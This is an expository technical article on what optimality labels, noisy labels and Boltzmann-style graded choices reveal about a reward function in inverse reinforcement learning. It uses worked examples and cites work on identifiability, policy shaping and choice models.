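# What Binary Optimality Labels and Graded Feedback Can Reveal About a Reward Function

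## Rewards, feedback models and what it means to identify a reward

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from data about that person's behaviour or judgements, such as demonstrations of a task, choices between options, ratings, or marks on single actions. The system learns a reward function, which assigns a number to each step it could take, and then acts to maximise its total reward. Engineers use this method because writing a good reward function by hand is difficult for most real tasks. When the data are demonstrations, the problem is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which derives behaviour from a given reward.

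Inferring a reward from data is hard because many rewards fit the same data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention the extreme case of a constant reward, which makes every action optimal and so fits any record of optimal behaviour. More demonstrations cannot distinguish two rewards that lead to the same behaviour, so the reward is only partially identifiable. How much of it remains undetermined depends on the question the person answers and on how the answers vary. A person who only marks actions as optimal or not reveals less than one whose answers also change with how bad an action is. Stating exactly how much less requires some definitions.

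### Values, advantages and shortfalls

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions with finite sets of states s and actions a. Taking action a in state s leads to a random next state S′, with transition probabilities τ(s,a), and yields a reward R(s,a,S′). A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The best policies have the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

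Three functions describe how good states and actions are under a given reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define them as follows:

- V\*(s), the optimal value, is the expected discounted sum from s onwards for someone who acts optimally. It is the only function that satisfies V\*(s) = maxₐ E[R(s,a,S′) + γV\*(S′)] in every state.
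- Q\*(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) + γV\*(S′)] is the value of taking a now and acting optimally afterwards.
- A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s) is the optimal advantage.

Because V\*(s) is the largest Q\* available in s, the advantage A\* is zero for optimal actions and negative for the rest. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes A\* as how much an action reduces expected return relative to an optimal policy. The size of that reduction is the action's shortfall.

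A small example will serve throughout. A person faces one decision among actions a, b and c, after which nothing more happens. Two candidate rewards, R₁ and R₂, value the actions like this:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward under R₁ | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Advantage under R₁ | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| Reward under R₂ | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage under R₂ | 0 | −9 | −10 |

Both rewards rank a first, b second and c last. They differ only in whether b is nearly as good as a or nearly as bad as c. A system that takes b instead of a loses 1 if R₁ is the true reward and 9 if R₂ is.

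### Splitting a reward into values and advantages

Write R̄(s,a) for the expected immediate reward of an action, that is, E[R(s,a,S′)] with the next state drawn from τ(s,a). The definition of Q\* then reads Q\*(s,a) = R̄(s,a) + γE[V\*(S′)]. Move the last term to the other side, replace Q\* by V\* + A\*, and the result is

**R̄(s,a) = V\*(s) − γE[V\*(S′)] + A\*(s,a).**

The identity is useful because it also works in reverse. Substituting any numbers V(s), and any numbers A(s,a) that are never positive and include at least one zero in each state, into the right-hand side gives a reward. Under that reward, the maximum of R̄(s,a) + γE[V(S′)] over actions is V(s) plus the largest A(s,a), which equals V(s) because the largest A(s,a) is zero. So V satisfies the equation that only V\* satisfies, and the chosen V and A are the optimal values and advantages of the new reward. V and A can be chosen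 independently, except that by convention a state where the task has ended is worth zero.

Counting gives the same picture. With n states and k actions there are nk expected rewards. The values account for n of them and the advantages for n(k−1), since one advantage in each state must be zero. Cao and colleagues find the same split for a person who chooses at random, trading reward against unpredictability. The choice probabilities supply n(k−1) numbers, and n state values remain completely free. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write every reward compatible with an expert's behaviour in this form too, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. (Their printed formula adds the next state's value where it should subtract it.)

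In the running example the task ends after one decision, so the identity reduces to R̄ = 10 + A\*. In longer tasks the advantage combines immediate and future reward. Suppose γ is 0.9, waiting gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with value 10, and stopping gives a reward of 9 and ends the task. Both actions have a Q\* of 9, so both are optimal and have zero advantage. The identity recovers their rewards, 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for waiting and 9 − 0 = 9 for stopping, but it needs the state values to do so. Someone who knew only the advantages could not tell when the reward arrives.

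### Feedback as a function of the reward

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of feedback as a function f that takes a reward R and returns everything that unlimited data of that kind would show. For error-free optimality labels, f(R) is a table of which actions are optimal in each state. For noisy choices, f(R) is a table of choice probabilities, which a learner with unlimited data knows exactly. This function, the feedback model, is an assumption about the person giving the feedback. Whether a learner can do without such an assumption is a separate problem.

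Two rewards with f(R₁) = f(R₂) are indistinguishable. The invariance partition of f sorts all possible rewards into groups that produce identical feedback. A learner with unlimited data and a correct model can find the group that contains the true reward, but the data can't narrow the choice further. Choosing one reward from the group requires something besides the data, such as a bias towards simple rewards built into the algorithm. In the running example, R₁ and R₂ are in the same group under any feedback model that depends only on which action is best, or only on the order of the three.

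The usual way to describe these groups is by transformations. Feedback determines the reward *up to* a set of transformations when two rewards give the same feedback if and only if some transformation in the set turns one into the other. Proving this takes two steps. The first is to show that the transformations leave the feedback unchanged, which is often easy. The second, usually harder, is to show that any two rewards that give the same feedback differ by one of these transformations. Without the second step, the set may omit some changes to the reward that leave the feedback unchanged.

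Partitions also let us compare kinds of feedback. A source f is *no more ambiguous than* g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), so that each group of f lies inside a single group of g. If the converse fails, f is strictly less ambiguous. Whenever g's output can be computed from f's, f is no more ambiguous than g. For example, advantages are no more ambiguous than optimality labels, because the labels can be read off from which advantages are zero. They are strictly less ambiguous, since R₁ and R₂ have the same labels but different advantages. The same test applies when g is whatever we want to compute from the reward. Feedback f is then guaranteed to suffice exactly when it is no more ambiguous than g.

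*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint that some rewards satisfy and others don't, rather than starting from a function. Several pieces of feedback together keep only the rewards that satisfy all the constraints. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with imperfect demonstrators. It assumes only an upper bound on how much expected reward each demonstrator loses, and does not model how the mistakes arise. The bound does not determine what a demonstrator will do under a given reward, so the sets of rewards compatible with different behaviours overlap and do not form a partition.

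Lazzati and Metelli also object that the partition approach is qualitative. It counts a group as a failure if two rewards in it differ for the intended use, whether the difference is tiny or disastrous. The objection is fair when the goal is to decide what to do with an ambiguous reward. It has less force when the question is only which rewards a kind of feedback can distinguish, since the partition is the right object for answering that.

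### Shaping and redistribution

Two transformations come up constantly. The first is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for states where the task has ended, and change the reward to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole course of behaviour, the additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀). The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁), and later steps continue the pattern. The remaining −Φ(s₀) depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. As Skalse and colleagues explain, V\* and Q\* both fall by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, is unchanged. In the identity, shaping therefore changes only the values. Setting Φ to −5 at the decision in the running example turns R₁ from 10, 9, 0 into 15, 14, 5, but the shortfalls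 are still 0, 1 and 10. Because shaping never changes the shortfalls, it cannot turn R₁ into R₂.

The second transformation moves reward among an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. Skalse and colleagues call it S′-redistribution. Suppose going for a walk is equally likely to lead to sun or rain. Rewards of 6 for sun and 4 for rain have the same average as rewards of 10 and 0, so Q\* and everything computed from it are the same in both cases. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward of a step that cannot happen.

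Many authors let the reward depend only on the state and action, which leaves nothing to redistribute. Skalse and Abate point out that this simplification is harmless only if the transition probabilities are fixed. For example, if the chance of sun rises to 90%, the first version of the walk has an average reward of 5.8 and the second has an average reward of 9.

Two rewards have the same A\* exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and redistribution. If they have the same A\*, subtracting one identity from the other cancels the advantages and leaves a difference in expected reward of D(s) − γE[D(S′)], where D is the difference between the two optimal value functions. This difference is potential shaping, and whatever difference between the rewards remains after it averages to zero over next states, so it is redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove this result as a lemma for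 their theorems about policies.

The lemma implies that if a person's answers depend on the reward only through A\*, no number of answers can distinguish rewards that differ by shaping or redistribution. This limit applies to optimality labels and to Boltzmann choice, in which a person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βA\*), where β sets how strongly the choices favour better actions. Optimality labels show only where A\* is zero, while Boltzmann choice reveals all of A\* if β is known.

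Other feedback lies outside the class. Exact total rewards for whole episodes are sensitive to redistribution, because they reflect what happened after each particular next state, but some kinds of shaping leave them unchanged. Q\* is unchanged by redistribution but changes under these kinds of shaping. Neither source is more ambiguous than the other, and Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources that are incomparable in this way always leaves strictly less ambiguity than either alone.

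### Order, size and the word "binary"

Ordinal information about a set of options tells us their order. Cardinal information also includes the relative sizes of the gaps between them. R₁ and R₂ order the options the same way but differ cardinally, because the gap between a and b is a tenth of the gap between a and c under R₁ and nine tenths of it under R₂. Cardinal information in this sense does not have to fix a zero point or a unit. For example, rewards of 20, 18 and 0 for a, b and c have the same relative gaps as R₁, and so do rewards of 15, 14 and 5.

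Feedback can be called "binary" because the person has only two possible answers, or because the probability of each answer doesn't depend on the size of the shortfall. These properties are independent, so yes-or-no feedback need not be ordinal and numerical feedback need not be cardinal.

| Feedback | Possible answers | Does the answer, or its chance, change with the size of the shortfall? |
|---|---|---|
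| Optimality label, error-free | 2 | No |
| Optimality label, wrong 10% of the time | 2 | No |
| Comparison of two actions, error-free | 2 | No |
| Comparison of two actions, with more mistakes when they are close in value | 2 | Yes |
| Full ranking of a, b and c, error-free and without ties | 6 | No |
| A number equal to the shortfall | Unlimited | Yes |

In the fourth row, each answer is only a choice between two items, yet the frequency of each answer carries information about the size of the gap between their rewards. Skalse and colleagues make this point about comparisons with Boltzmann noise, which are less ambiguous than noiseless ones because the noise depends on the reward. Noise at a flat 10% rate doesn't reveal the size of the gap.

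Published papers do not use "binary" and "ordinal" consistently. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) groups several methods for training language models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, under "ordinal, binary feedback" because they learn from choices between two responses. It lists another method, KTO, under "binary ratings", where each response gets its own rating. In *When Less Is More* (2025), "binary" means a two-way comparison only, and "ordinal" means a comparison that also records a level of strength, such as whether a team won by 1 to 7 points or by 42 or more. The ordinal data in *When Less Is More* therefore contain some of the information about the size of a difference that *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* finds missing from ordinal data.

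Researchers can ask for that information directly, and *ResponseRank* (2025) surveys several ways of doing so. In one, the person moves a slider between −1 and 1, and its distance from the centre is assumed to be proportional to the difference in reward. In another, the person sorts items into tiers such as good, acceptable and dangerous, then states how large one gap is relative to another. These methods all give graded feedback, but they make a substantial assumption about the response scale, namely that people can report such magnitudes.

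An optimality label also differs from a two-way comparison, even when both are free of error. The label shows only whether an action is the best one available. Under R₁, b is worth nine tenths as much as a but is labelled "not optimal", the same as c. The labels therefore leave b and c unordered, and a reward of 10, 0, 9 would produce the same labels. Comparing b with c would show which is better. If a is removed, b becomes optimal and its label changes, but the result of comparing b with c stays the same. When only two actions are available, the distinction disappears, because marking the optimal one amounts to comparing the pair.

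## What labels of optimal and non-optimal actions reveal

Suppose a person labels every action in every state without error. For each state s, the labels give the set O(s) of optimal actions, which are the actions with A\*(s,a) = 0. Each state has at least one. The labels contain the same information as the set of optimal policies, which are the policies that achieve V\*(s) from every state s. A policy is optimal exactly when it takes only actions in O(s) in each state s, so the labels determine the optimal policies. An action is in O(s) exactly when some optimal policy takes it in s, so the optimal policies also determine the labels. A single optimal policy is enough to determine the labels if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. Skalse and colleagues call such a policy maximally supportive.

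Because of this equivalence, results about inferring rewards from optimal behaviour, the original problem of inverse reinforcement learning, also apply to optimality labels.

### Building every compatible reward

The identity that splits a reward into values and advantages gives a recipe for every reward that fits a table of labels. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, with zero for states where the task has ended. Set A(s,a) to zero for the actions in O(s) and to any negative number for the others. Then let

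**R̄(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S′)] + A(s,a).**

The chosen numbers are the optimal values and advantages of the new reward, so its optimal actions are exactly those in O(s). The recipe can also produce every reward that fits the labels, because putting such a reward's own V\* and A\* into the formula returns its expected rewards. The last step is to assign rewards to the possible next states in any way that averages to the expected reward.

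Consider a task with two decisions and γ = 0.9. In the first state a person can wait, which leads to the second state, or stop, which ends the task. In the second state the person can take a prize or refuse it, and the task ends either way. The labels mark waiting and taking as optimal. Here are two rewards that the recipe produces:

| Chosen numbers | Wait | Stop | Take | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
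| State values 9 and 10, shortfalls 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| State values 0 and 100, shortfalls 3 and 50 | −90 | −3 | 100 | 50 |

Both rewards give the same four labels. Under the first, only the prize matters. The second gives a large penalty for waiting, which the prize just offsets, and refusing the prize is still worth half as much as taking it.

Skalse and colleagues express the same result in terms of transformations. In their definition, an optimality-preserving transformation turns R₁ into R₂ if there is a function Ψ such that

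E[R₂(s,a,S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. The difference between the two sides is the shortfall in the recipe. Their theorem is that the set of optimal policies, or a single maximally supportive one, determines the reward up to these transformations.

The proof starts from the fact that every state has at least one optimal action, so Ψ(s) equals the largest value of the left-hand side over all actions. Only the optimal value function of R₂ satisfies that equation in every state, so Ψ must be that function, and the actions that attain equality are the optimal actions of R₂. Conversely, if R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁, the optimal value function of R₂ can serve as Ψ. R₁ enters the definition of the transformation only through its optimal actions, so R₂ can differ from R₁ in every other way.

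Lindner and colleagues credit the explicit recipe to *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021). *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the values and advantages can change from step to step. It also gives an example in which the same values and advantages produce a reward between −1 and 1 under one set of transition probabilities but outside that range under another. A learner therefore needs the transition probabilities as well as the labels to find the compatible rewards.

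### Ng and Russell's inequalities

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the earliest characterisation of all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, in the form of inequalities. As Skalse and Abate note, the paper assumes that the reward depends only on the current state. Every action available in a state then has the same immediate reward, and actions differ only in the states they lead to.

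Call the policy's action a₁ in every state, and let Pₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent always takes action a. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, derives the condition from the definition of an optimal policy. Action a₁ is optimal in every state exactly when P\_{a₁}V ≥ PₐV in every entry, for every other action a, where V is the vector of state values under the policy. Since V = R + γP\_{a₁}V, it follows that V = (I − γP\_{a₁})⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The condition on the reward is therefore

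**(P\_{a₁} − Pₐ)(I − γP\_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.**

Each entry on the left is the shortfall of action a in one state, divided by γ. The inequalities therefore require every shortfall to be zero or more, which is the same condition as in the recipe. They are also linear in R, so standard linear programming software can search for solutions.

Unlike in the recipe, a learner with state-only rewards can't choose values and advantages independently, because A\*(s,a) is γ times the difference between the entries of PₐV and P\_{a₁}V for state s. The reward has only n free numbers for n states, and some tables of labels are impossible. For example, two actions with the same transition probabilities in a state must have the same label there. When the reward can depend on the action, every table with at least one optimal action in each state is possible, so the labels in one state don't restrict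 the labels in another.

The other difference is that the inequalities allow a zero shortfall for any action, so R = 0 is always a solution. To avoid such solutions, Ng and Russell added a rule that prefers the reward with the largest total gap between the policy's action and the next best one, subject to a limit on the size of the reward. In the running example, where a is optimal and b and c are not, this rule gives rewards of 10, 0 and 0 if rewards must lie between 0 and 10.

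Another approach is to average over the compatible rewards. If all rewards between 0 and 10 are equally likely, those that make a the best action average 7.5 for a and 3.75 each for b and c. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that this seemingly neutral assumption favours some policies, because in longer tasks some policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards. They propose weights that remove this bias. In the running example, both the largest-gap rule and the average give b and c the same reward because b and c have the same label, but the size of that reward comes from the method rather than from the person.

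### How much stays open

Actions b and c have negative advantages under both R₁ and R₂, so the two rewards produce identical labels. Rewards of 10, 9.99 and 0 for a, b and c also produce these labels, as do rewards of 10, −1000 and 9. The label on b reveals only that its shortfall is greater than zero.

If each of n states has k actions and exactly one of them is optimal, the recipe leaves n state values and n(k−1) negative advantages to choose. That makes nk free numbers, the same as the number of expected rewards. The labels impose only strict inequalities, so small enough changes to the expected rewards leave every label the same. The labels therefore rule out many reward functions without reducing the dimension of the set of possible expected rewards.

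Let δ be the smallest shortfall in Q\* of any non-optimal action. If every expected reward changes by less than δ(1−γ)/2, then every Q\* changes by less than δ/2, so each non-optimal action still has a lower Q\* than the optimal actions in the same state. For example, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, all the expected rewards can change at once by almost 0.05 each without making a non-optimal action optimal.

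Ties for the best action remove dimensions from the set of possible reward functions. If m actions in a state are optimal, their advantages are all zero, which gives m − 1 equations. The labels determine all the advantages only when every action in every state is optimal. In that case, only the n state values remain unknown, as with Boltzmann choices with a known β. Exact ties are unusual, however. If the nk expected rewards were drawn jointly from a continuous probability distribution, the probability of a tie for the best action would be zero.

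With n states, k actions per state and no ties for the optimal action, there are kⁿ possible tables of labels, so a complete table carries at most n log₂k bits of information. For three actions, that is less than 1.6 bits per state. Repeating error-free labels adds no information.

The compatible rewards form a cone, meaning that multiplying one by a positive number, or adding two together, gives another compatible reward. For example, R₁ + R₂ assigns 20, 10 and 0 to the three actions and produces the same labels. Kim and colleagues describe the set as a normal cone, which contains every reward under which the expert's behaviour earns at least as much reward as any alternative. They fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to one. This removes one degree of freedom but doesn't determine how far each non-optimal action falls short of the best one. On this scale,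 R₁ still assigns about 0.53, 0.47 and 0, while R₂ assigns about 0.91, 0.09 and 0.

### When demonstrations leave gaps in the table

A full table requires a label for every action in every state. Demonstrations of optimal behaviour often provide less, because an expert with several optimal actions may show only one.

Suppose an expert always takes a. If the learner can't assume that the other actions are worse, their advantages may be zero or negative, and the recipe has to allow both. The zero reward then fits any behaviour, and the sets of rewards compatible with different behaviours overlap. For example, rewards of 10, 10 and 0 fit both an expert who always takes a and one who always takes b, while R₁ fits only the expert who takes a. Skalse and colleagues note that transformations can't describe this case well, because the compatible sets no longer partition the rewards.

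They avoid the problem by assuming that the expert's policy is maximally supportive, so that any action the expert never takes is not optimal. This is a strong assumption, but they argue that violating it does little harm when the goal is to find an optimal policy. Suppose the true rewards for actions a, b and c are 10, 10 and 0, and the expert happens to take only a. The learner wrongly concludes that b is worse than a, but it still chooses a, which is optimal. A learner that drops the assumption could infer a reward of zero for every action and then choose c.

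Skalse and colleagues also assume that the expert's policy depends only on which actions are optimal. An expert with two optimal actions can choose between them with any probabilities, and the digits of those probabilities could in principle encode the whole reward function. The assumption rules out such codes and prevents a learner from treating an expert's habitual preference between two equally good actions as evidence about their values.

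Demonstrations can also leave entire states unlabeled, because an expert who follows an optimal policy visits only the states that policy reaches. Skalse and colleagues handle this with a more general transformation, in which O(s) must match the expert's optimal actions in visited states but can be any non-empty set elsewhere. They prove that demonstrations from a maximally supportive optimal policy determine the reward up to these transformations.

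Demonstrations leave the reward in unvisited states almost unconstrained. Suppose an expert can stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, or enter a room that no demonstration covers. The expert always stops. With γ = 0.9, this implies that r + 0.9V < 1, where r is the reward for entering and V is the value of being in the room. The room could have a value of 100 if the reward for entering is below −89. If the reward for entering is known to be zero, V must be less than about 1.11. The expert's choice therefore limits the total value of entering, but it doesn't show how that value divides between the reward for entering and the value of being in the room.

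Labels can cover states that more demonstrations would still miss, because a person can label actions in a state that no competent agent would ever reach.

### Labels with a constant error rate

Real labels contain mistakes. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) give the simplest model of these mistakes in *Policy Shaping*. A person watches a learning agent and marks its actions "right" or "wrong", and they treat these marks as labels of optimality. Feedback arrives after each action with probability L, and when it arrives, it is correct with probability C, which they call its consistency. They assume that the person knows the right answer and that errors come from noise in communication. C is the same for every action, however good or bad.

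Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the probability of those labels is proportional to Cʳ(1−C)ʷ. If it is not, the probability is proportional to (1−C)ʳCʷ. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

**P(optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ), where Δ = r − w.**

With C = 0.8, a single "right" label gives an action a probability of 0.8 of being optimal, and three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give it 64/65, or about 0.98. For states with only one optimal action, Griffith and colleagues use a second formula that also accounts for the labels on the other actions. The probability that action a is optimal is then proportional to C^Δₐ(1−C)^D, where D is the sum of Δ over the other actions.

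If each label is correct with probability C, then with unlimited labels the share of "right" labels approaches C for an optimal action and 1 − C for any other. A learner that knows C exceeds one half can identify the optimal actions as those with mostly "right" labels, even if it doesn't know C exactly. If the learner doesn't know this, two explanations may fit the same labels. With two actions, for example, shares of 80% and 20% could come from a labeller who is right 80% of the time and considers the first action optimal, or from one who is wrong 80% of the time and considers the second optimal. If C is exactly one half, the labels give no information about which actions are optimal.

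The number of labels needed depends heavily on C. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, 26 labels per action are enough to reduce the chance of a misleading majority to 1% when C is 0.8, and about 920 are enough when C is 0.55.

More labels can't reveal the shortfalls. With C = 0.8, the labeller calls a "right" 80% of the time and b and c "right" 20% of the time, under both R₁ and R₂. The labeller's errors add uncertainty that more data can remove, but they give no information about the size of the shortfalls. They would if the labeller made more mistakes about b when b was nearly as good as a.

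The formula makes the ratio of b's probability to c's equal to (C/(1−C)) raised to the power of the difference in their Δ. This resembles Boltzmann choice, with label counts in place of values, which makes the formula easy to misread. Suppose b has one "right" and two "wrong" labels, while c has two "right" and eight "wrong". With C = 0.8, the second formula makes b 1,024 times as likely as c to be the optimal action. This is mainly because the person has labelled b fewer times, which leaves less evidence against it, so the ratio does not measure how good b is.

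### Policy shaping and the conversion of labels into rewards

Before policy shaping, most systems that learned from "right" and "wrong" labels converted them into numbers, such as +1 and −1, and added these to the reward. The labels don't specify how large the numbers should be, and Griffith and colleagues had to choose their sizes separately for each task in their comparisons. For the traditional method, they used ±100 in a small version of Pac-Man but ±1 in a small version of Frogger, where larger numbers could leave the agent in endless loops.

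Their own algorithm, Advise, uses the labels only to estimate which action is optimal. It multiplies the resulting probabilities by those of an ordinary reinforcement learner that also receives the game's reward. They tested it with a simulated teacher, built from optimal actions a person had marked by hand. Where a state had several optimal actions, they subtracted 10 from the game's reward for all but one of them to satisfy the assumption of a single optimal action.

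Each method's score is its gain over the same learner without feedback across 300 episodes, as a share of the maximum possible reward. With an error-free label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.58 and 0.16 for the best alternative. With labels half the time and 80% accuracy, Advise led in Frogger by 0.22 to 0.09, but a method that converted labels into numbers led in Pac-Man by 0.25 to 0.13. When accuracy fell to 55%, the alternatives held back learning in several cases, while Advise did about as well as the learner without feedback, or better.

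Advise needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the labels almost useless. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these games, although Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can lead to worse policies when feedback is scarce. These experiments show that labels can speed up learning without being converted into rewards. They don't show that people make errors at a constant rate, because the teacher was simulated and followed the assumed error model.

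Later systems applied similar ideas to larger tasks. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network to estimate true optimality from noisy binary feedback, so that labels could inform decisions in states the person had never seen. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) also trained neural networks on labels, but returned to converting the output into a reward, adding 1 when the agent took the action that the networks confidently predicted to be best. Their system scored about 180 in the Atari game Bowling, compared with about 150 for a human expert.

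All of these methods depend on the person's knowledge of the task. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) notes that users of policy shaping need to know a near-optimal policy. Whether an action is optimal depends on everything that follows it, so a person who considers only the immediate result may label it incorrectly.

The wording of the question matters too. *FRESH* asked people whether an action was "good" or "bad" and assumed that exactly one action in each state was best. Under R₁, where a is worth 10 and b is worth 9, a person could reasonably call both good. Under R₂, where b is worth 1, the same person might call b bad. Those answers would depend on how far b falls short of a, so they would not be optimality labels.

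## What choices reveal when costly mistakes are rarer

A person whose answers depend on the size of the shortfall gives a learner information that optimality labels leave out. The standard model of such a person is Boltzmann choice. In state s, the probability of taking action a is

**π(a|s) = exp(βA\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βA\*(s,a′)),**

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. Economists reach this formula from a simple account of decisions, which van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) describe in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Before each decision, the person adds a random number to the value of every action and picks the action with the highest total. If the random numbers are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probabilities for a single decision are exactly those above. The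 random numbers often reverse a small difference in value but seldom a large one, so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

### From choice frequencies to shortfalls

Dividing the probability of a by the probability of b cancels the sum. Taking logarithms then gives

**log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)) = β(A\*(s,a) − A\*(s,b)).**

If a is optimal, A\*(s,a) is zero and the right-hand side is β times b's shortfall. The learner can identify the optimal action without being told, because the person takes it most often. If the learner also knows β, it can calculate every shortfall from the choice frequencies. Van der Laan and colleagues trace the idea of inferring differences in value from choice probabilities to a 1993 paper by Hotz and Miller.

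With β = 0.5, a person in the running example chooses as follows:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under R₁ | 62.0% | 37.6% | 0.4% |
| Under R₂ | 98.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

Under R₁, the person chooses a about 1.65 times as often as b. The logarithm of 1.65 is 0.5, and dividing by β gives b a shortfall of 1. Under R₂, the person chooses a 90 times as often as b, so the logarithm is 4.5 and the shortfall is 9. In both cases, a is chosen 148 times as often as c, whose shortfall is 10. The person with R₁ makes many more mistakes, but most of them are small, and the average loss per decision is only about 0.42.

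Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, for a known β, Boltzmann choice probabilities determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. The formula converts A\* into probabilities and the log ratio converts them back, so both contain the same information about the reward. Their lemma about rewards with the same A\* then completes the proof. Boltzmann choices therefore determine the size of every shortfall and leave only the state values unknown, whereas labels show only which shortfalls are positive.

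In the earlier task with two decisions, two different rewards produced identical labels. The first had shortfalls of 9 for stopping and 10 for refusing the prize, and the second had shortfalls of 3 and 50. At β = 0.1, a person with the first reward waits 71% of the time and takes the prize 73% of the time, while a person with the second waits 57% of the time and takes the prize more than 99% of the time, so a learner can easily tell the two rewards apart from these choices. But the learner can't distinguish the first reward (0 for waiting, 0 for stopping, 10 for taking and 0 for refusing) from one that gives −90, −9, 100 and 90 for the same actions, because the shortfalls are the same even though the state values differ.

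Economists often settle the state values by convention. They fix the immediate reward of one reference action in each state, for example by giving an outside option a reward of zero, as van der Laan and colleagues explain. Giving both stopping and refusing a reward of zero selects the first of the two rewards. If the person's true reward for stopping is −9, this convention selects the wrong reward, and no record of choices in this task would reveal the error.

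Noisy demonstrations also cover states that optimal ones can miss. A Boltzmann chooser takes every action with some positive probability, so unlimited demonstrations eventually cover every state that any behaviour could reach, including the room that the optimal expert never entered. Skalse and colleagues show that such demonstrations leave the same ambiguity about the reward as the full table of choice probabilities, except that rewards for unreachable steps can take any value.

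### People who anticipate their own noise

In longer tasks, the Boltzmann formula values each action as if the person will act optimally afterwards, even though they will choose noisily at later decisions too. The maximum causal entropy model, which Cao and colleagues study, avoids this inconsistency. In this model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, and the value of a state includes the bonuses they expect to collect from there.

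The Boltzmann and maximum entropy models can predict different most common actions. Suppose stopping gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while entering a room gives no reward and leads to a choice among ten exits, each worth zero. Stopping is optimal, and a Boltzmann chooser stops more often than not. But with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the ten exits add a bonus of log(10)/0.5, or about 4.6, to the value of the room, and a maximum entropy chooser enters 83% of the time. In both models, the log ratio of two choice probabilities equals β times the difference in value, but the maximum entropy values include these bonuses. A learner that assumed the wrong model would therefore misinterpret the choices.

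Skalse and colleagues prove that maximum entropy choices still leave the same ambiguity, determining the reward only up to potential shaping and redistribution. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier identification results for this model from finite tasks to much more general sets of states and actions. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that when β is 1, the logarithm of the choice probability is itself a reward that fits the choices. Under that reward, the value of each state is the logarithm of the sum of its choice probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities add up to one.

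### When β is unknown

The Boltzmann formula contains β and A\* only as a product, so multiplying the reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every choice probability the same. Choice probabilities of 62%, 37.6% and 0.4% fit R₁ with β = 0.5 and rewards of 100, 90 and 0 with β = 0.05 equally well. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed describe the two explanations in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) as a highly rational agent playing for low stakes and a highly irrational agent playing for high stakes.

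A learner that doesn't know β can still infer the ratio between shortfalls from the choices. Under R₁, the choices show that b's shortfall is a tenth of c's, and no change of scale turns that ratio into the nine tenths of R₂. The ratio is cardinal information, which error-free labels never provide.

One more fact about the size of the reward is enough to separate β from A\*. Given that c loses 10, the log ratio of 5 between a and c gives β = 0.5. Virk and colleagues use the same idea in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. They estimate the ratio of the reward's parameters to the noise level, then separate the two by assuming that the overall size of the parameters is known. If the assumed size is wrong by some factor, both estimates are wrong by that factor, but the relative importance of the parameters stays correct. The method fails if the players choose every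 action equally often, because that behaviour fits a reward of zero at any noise level. For Boltzmann choice, Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β only rescales the learned reward, which preserves the ranking of policies, and that no other error in the model is guaranteed to preserve that ranking.

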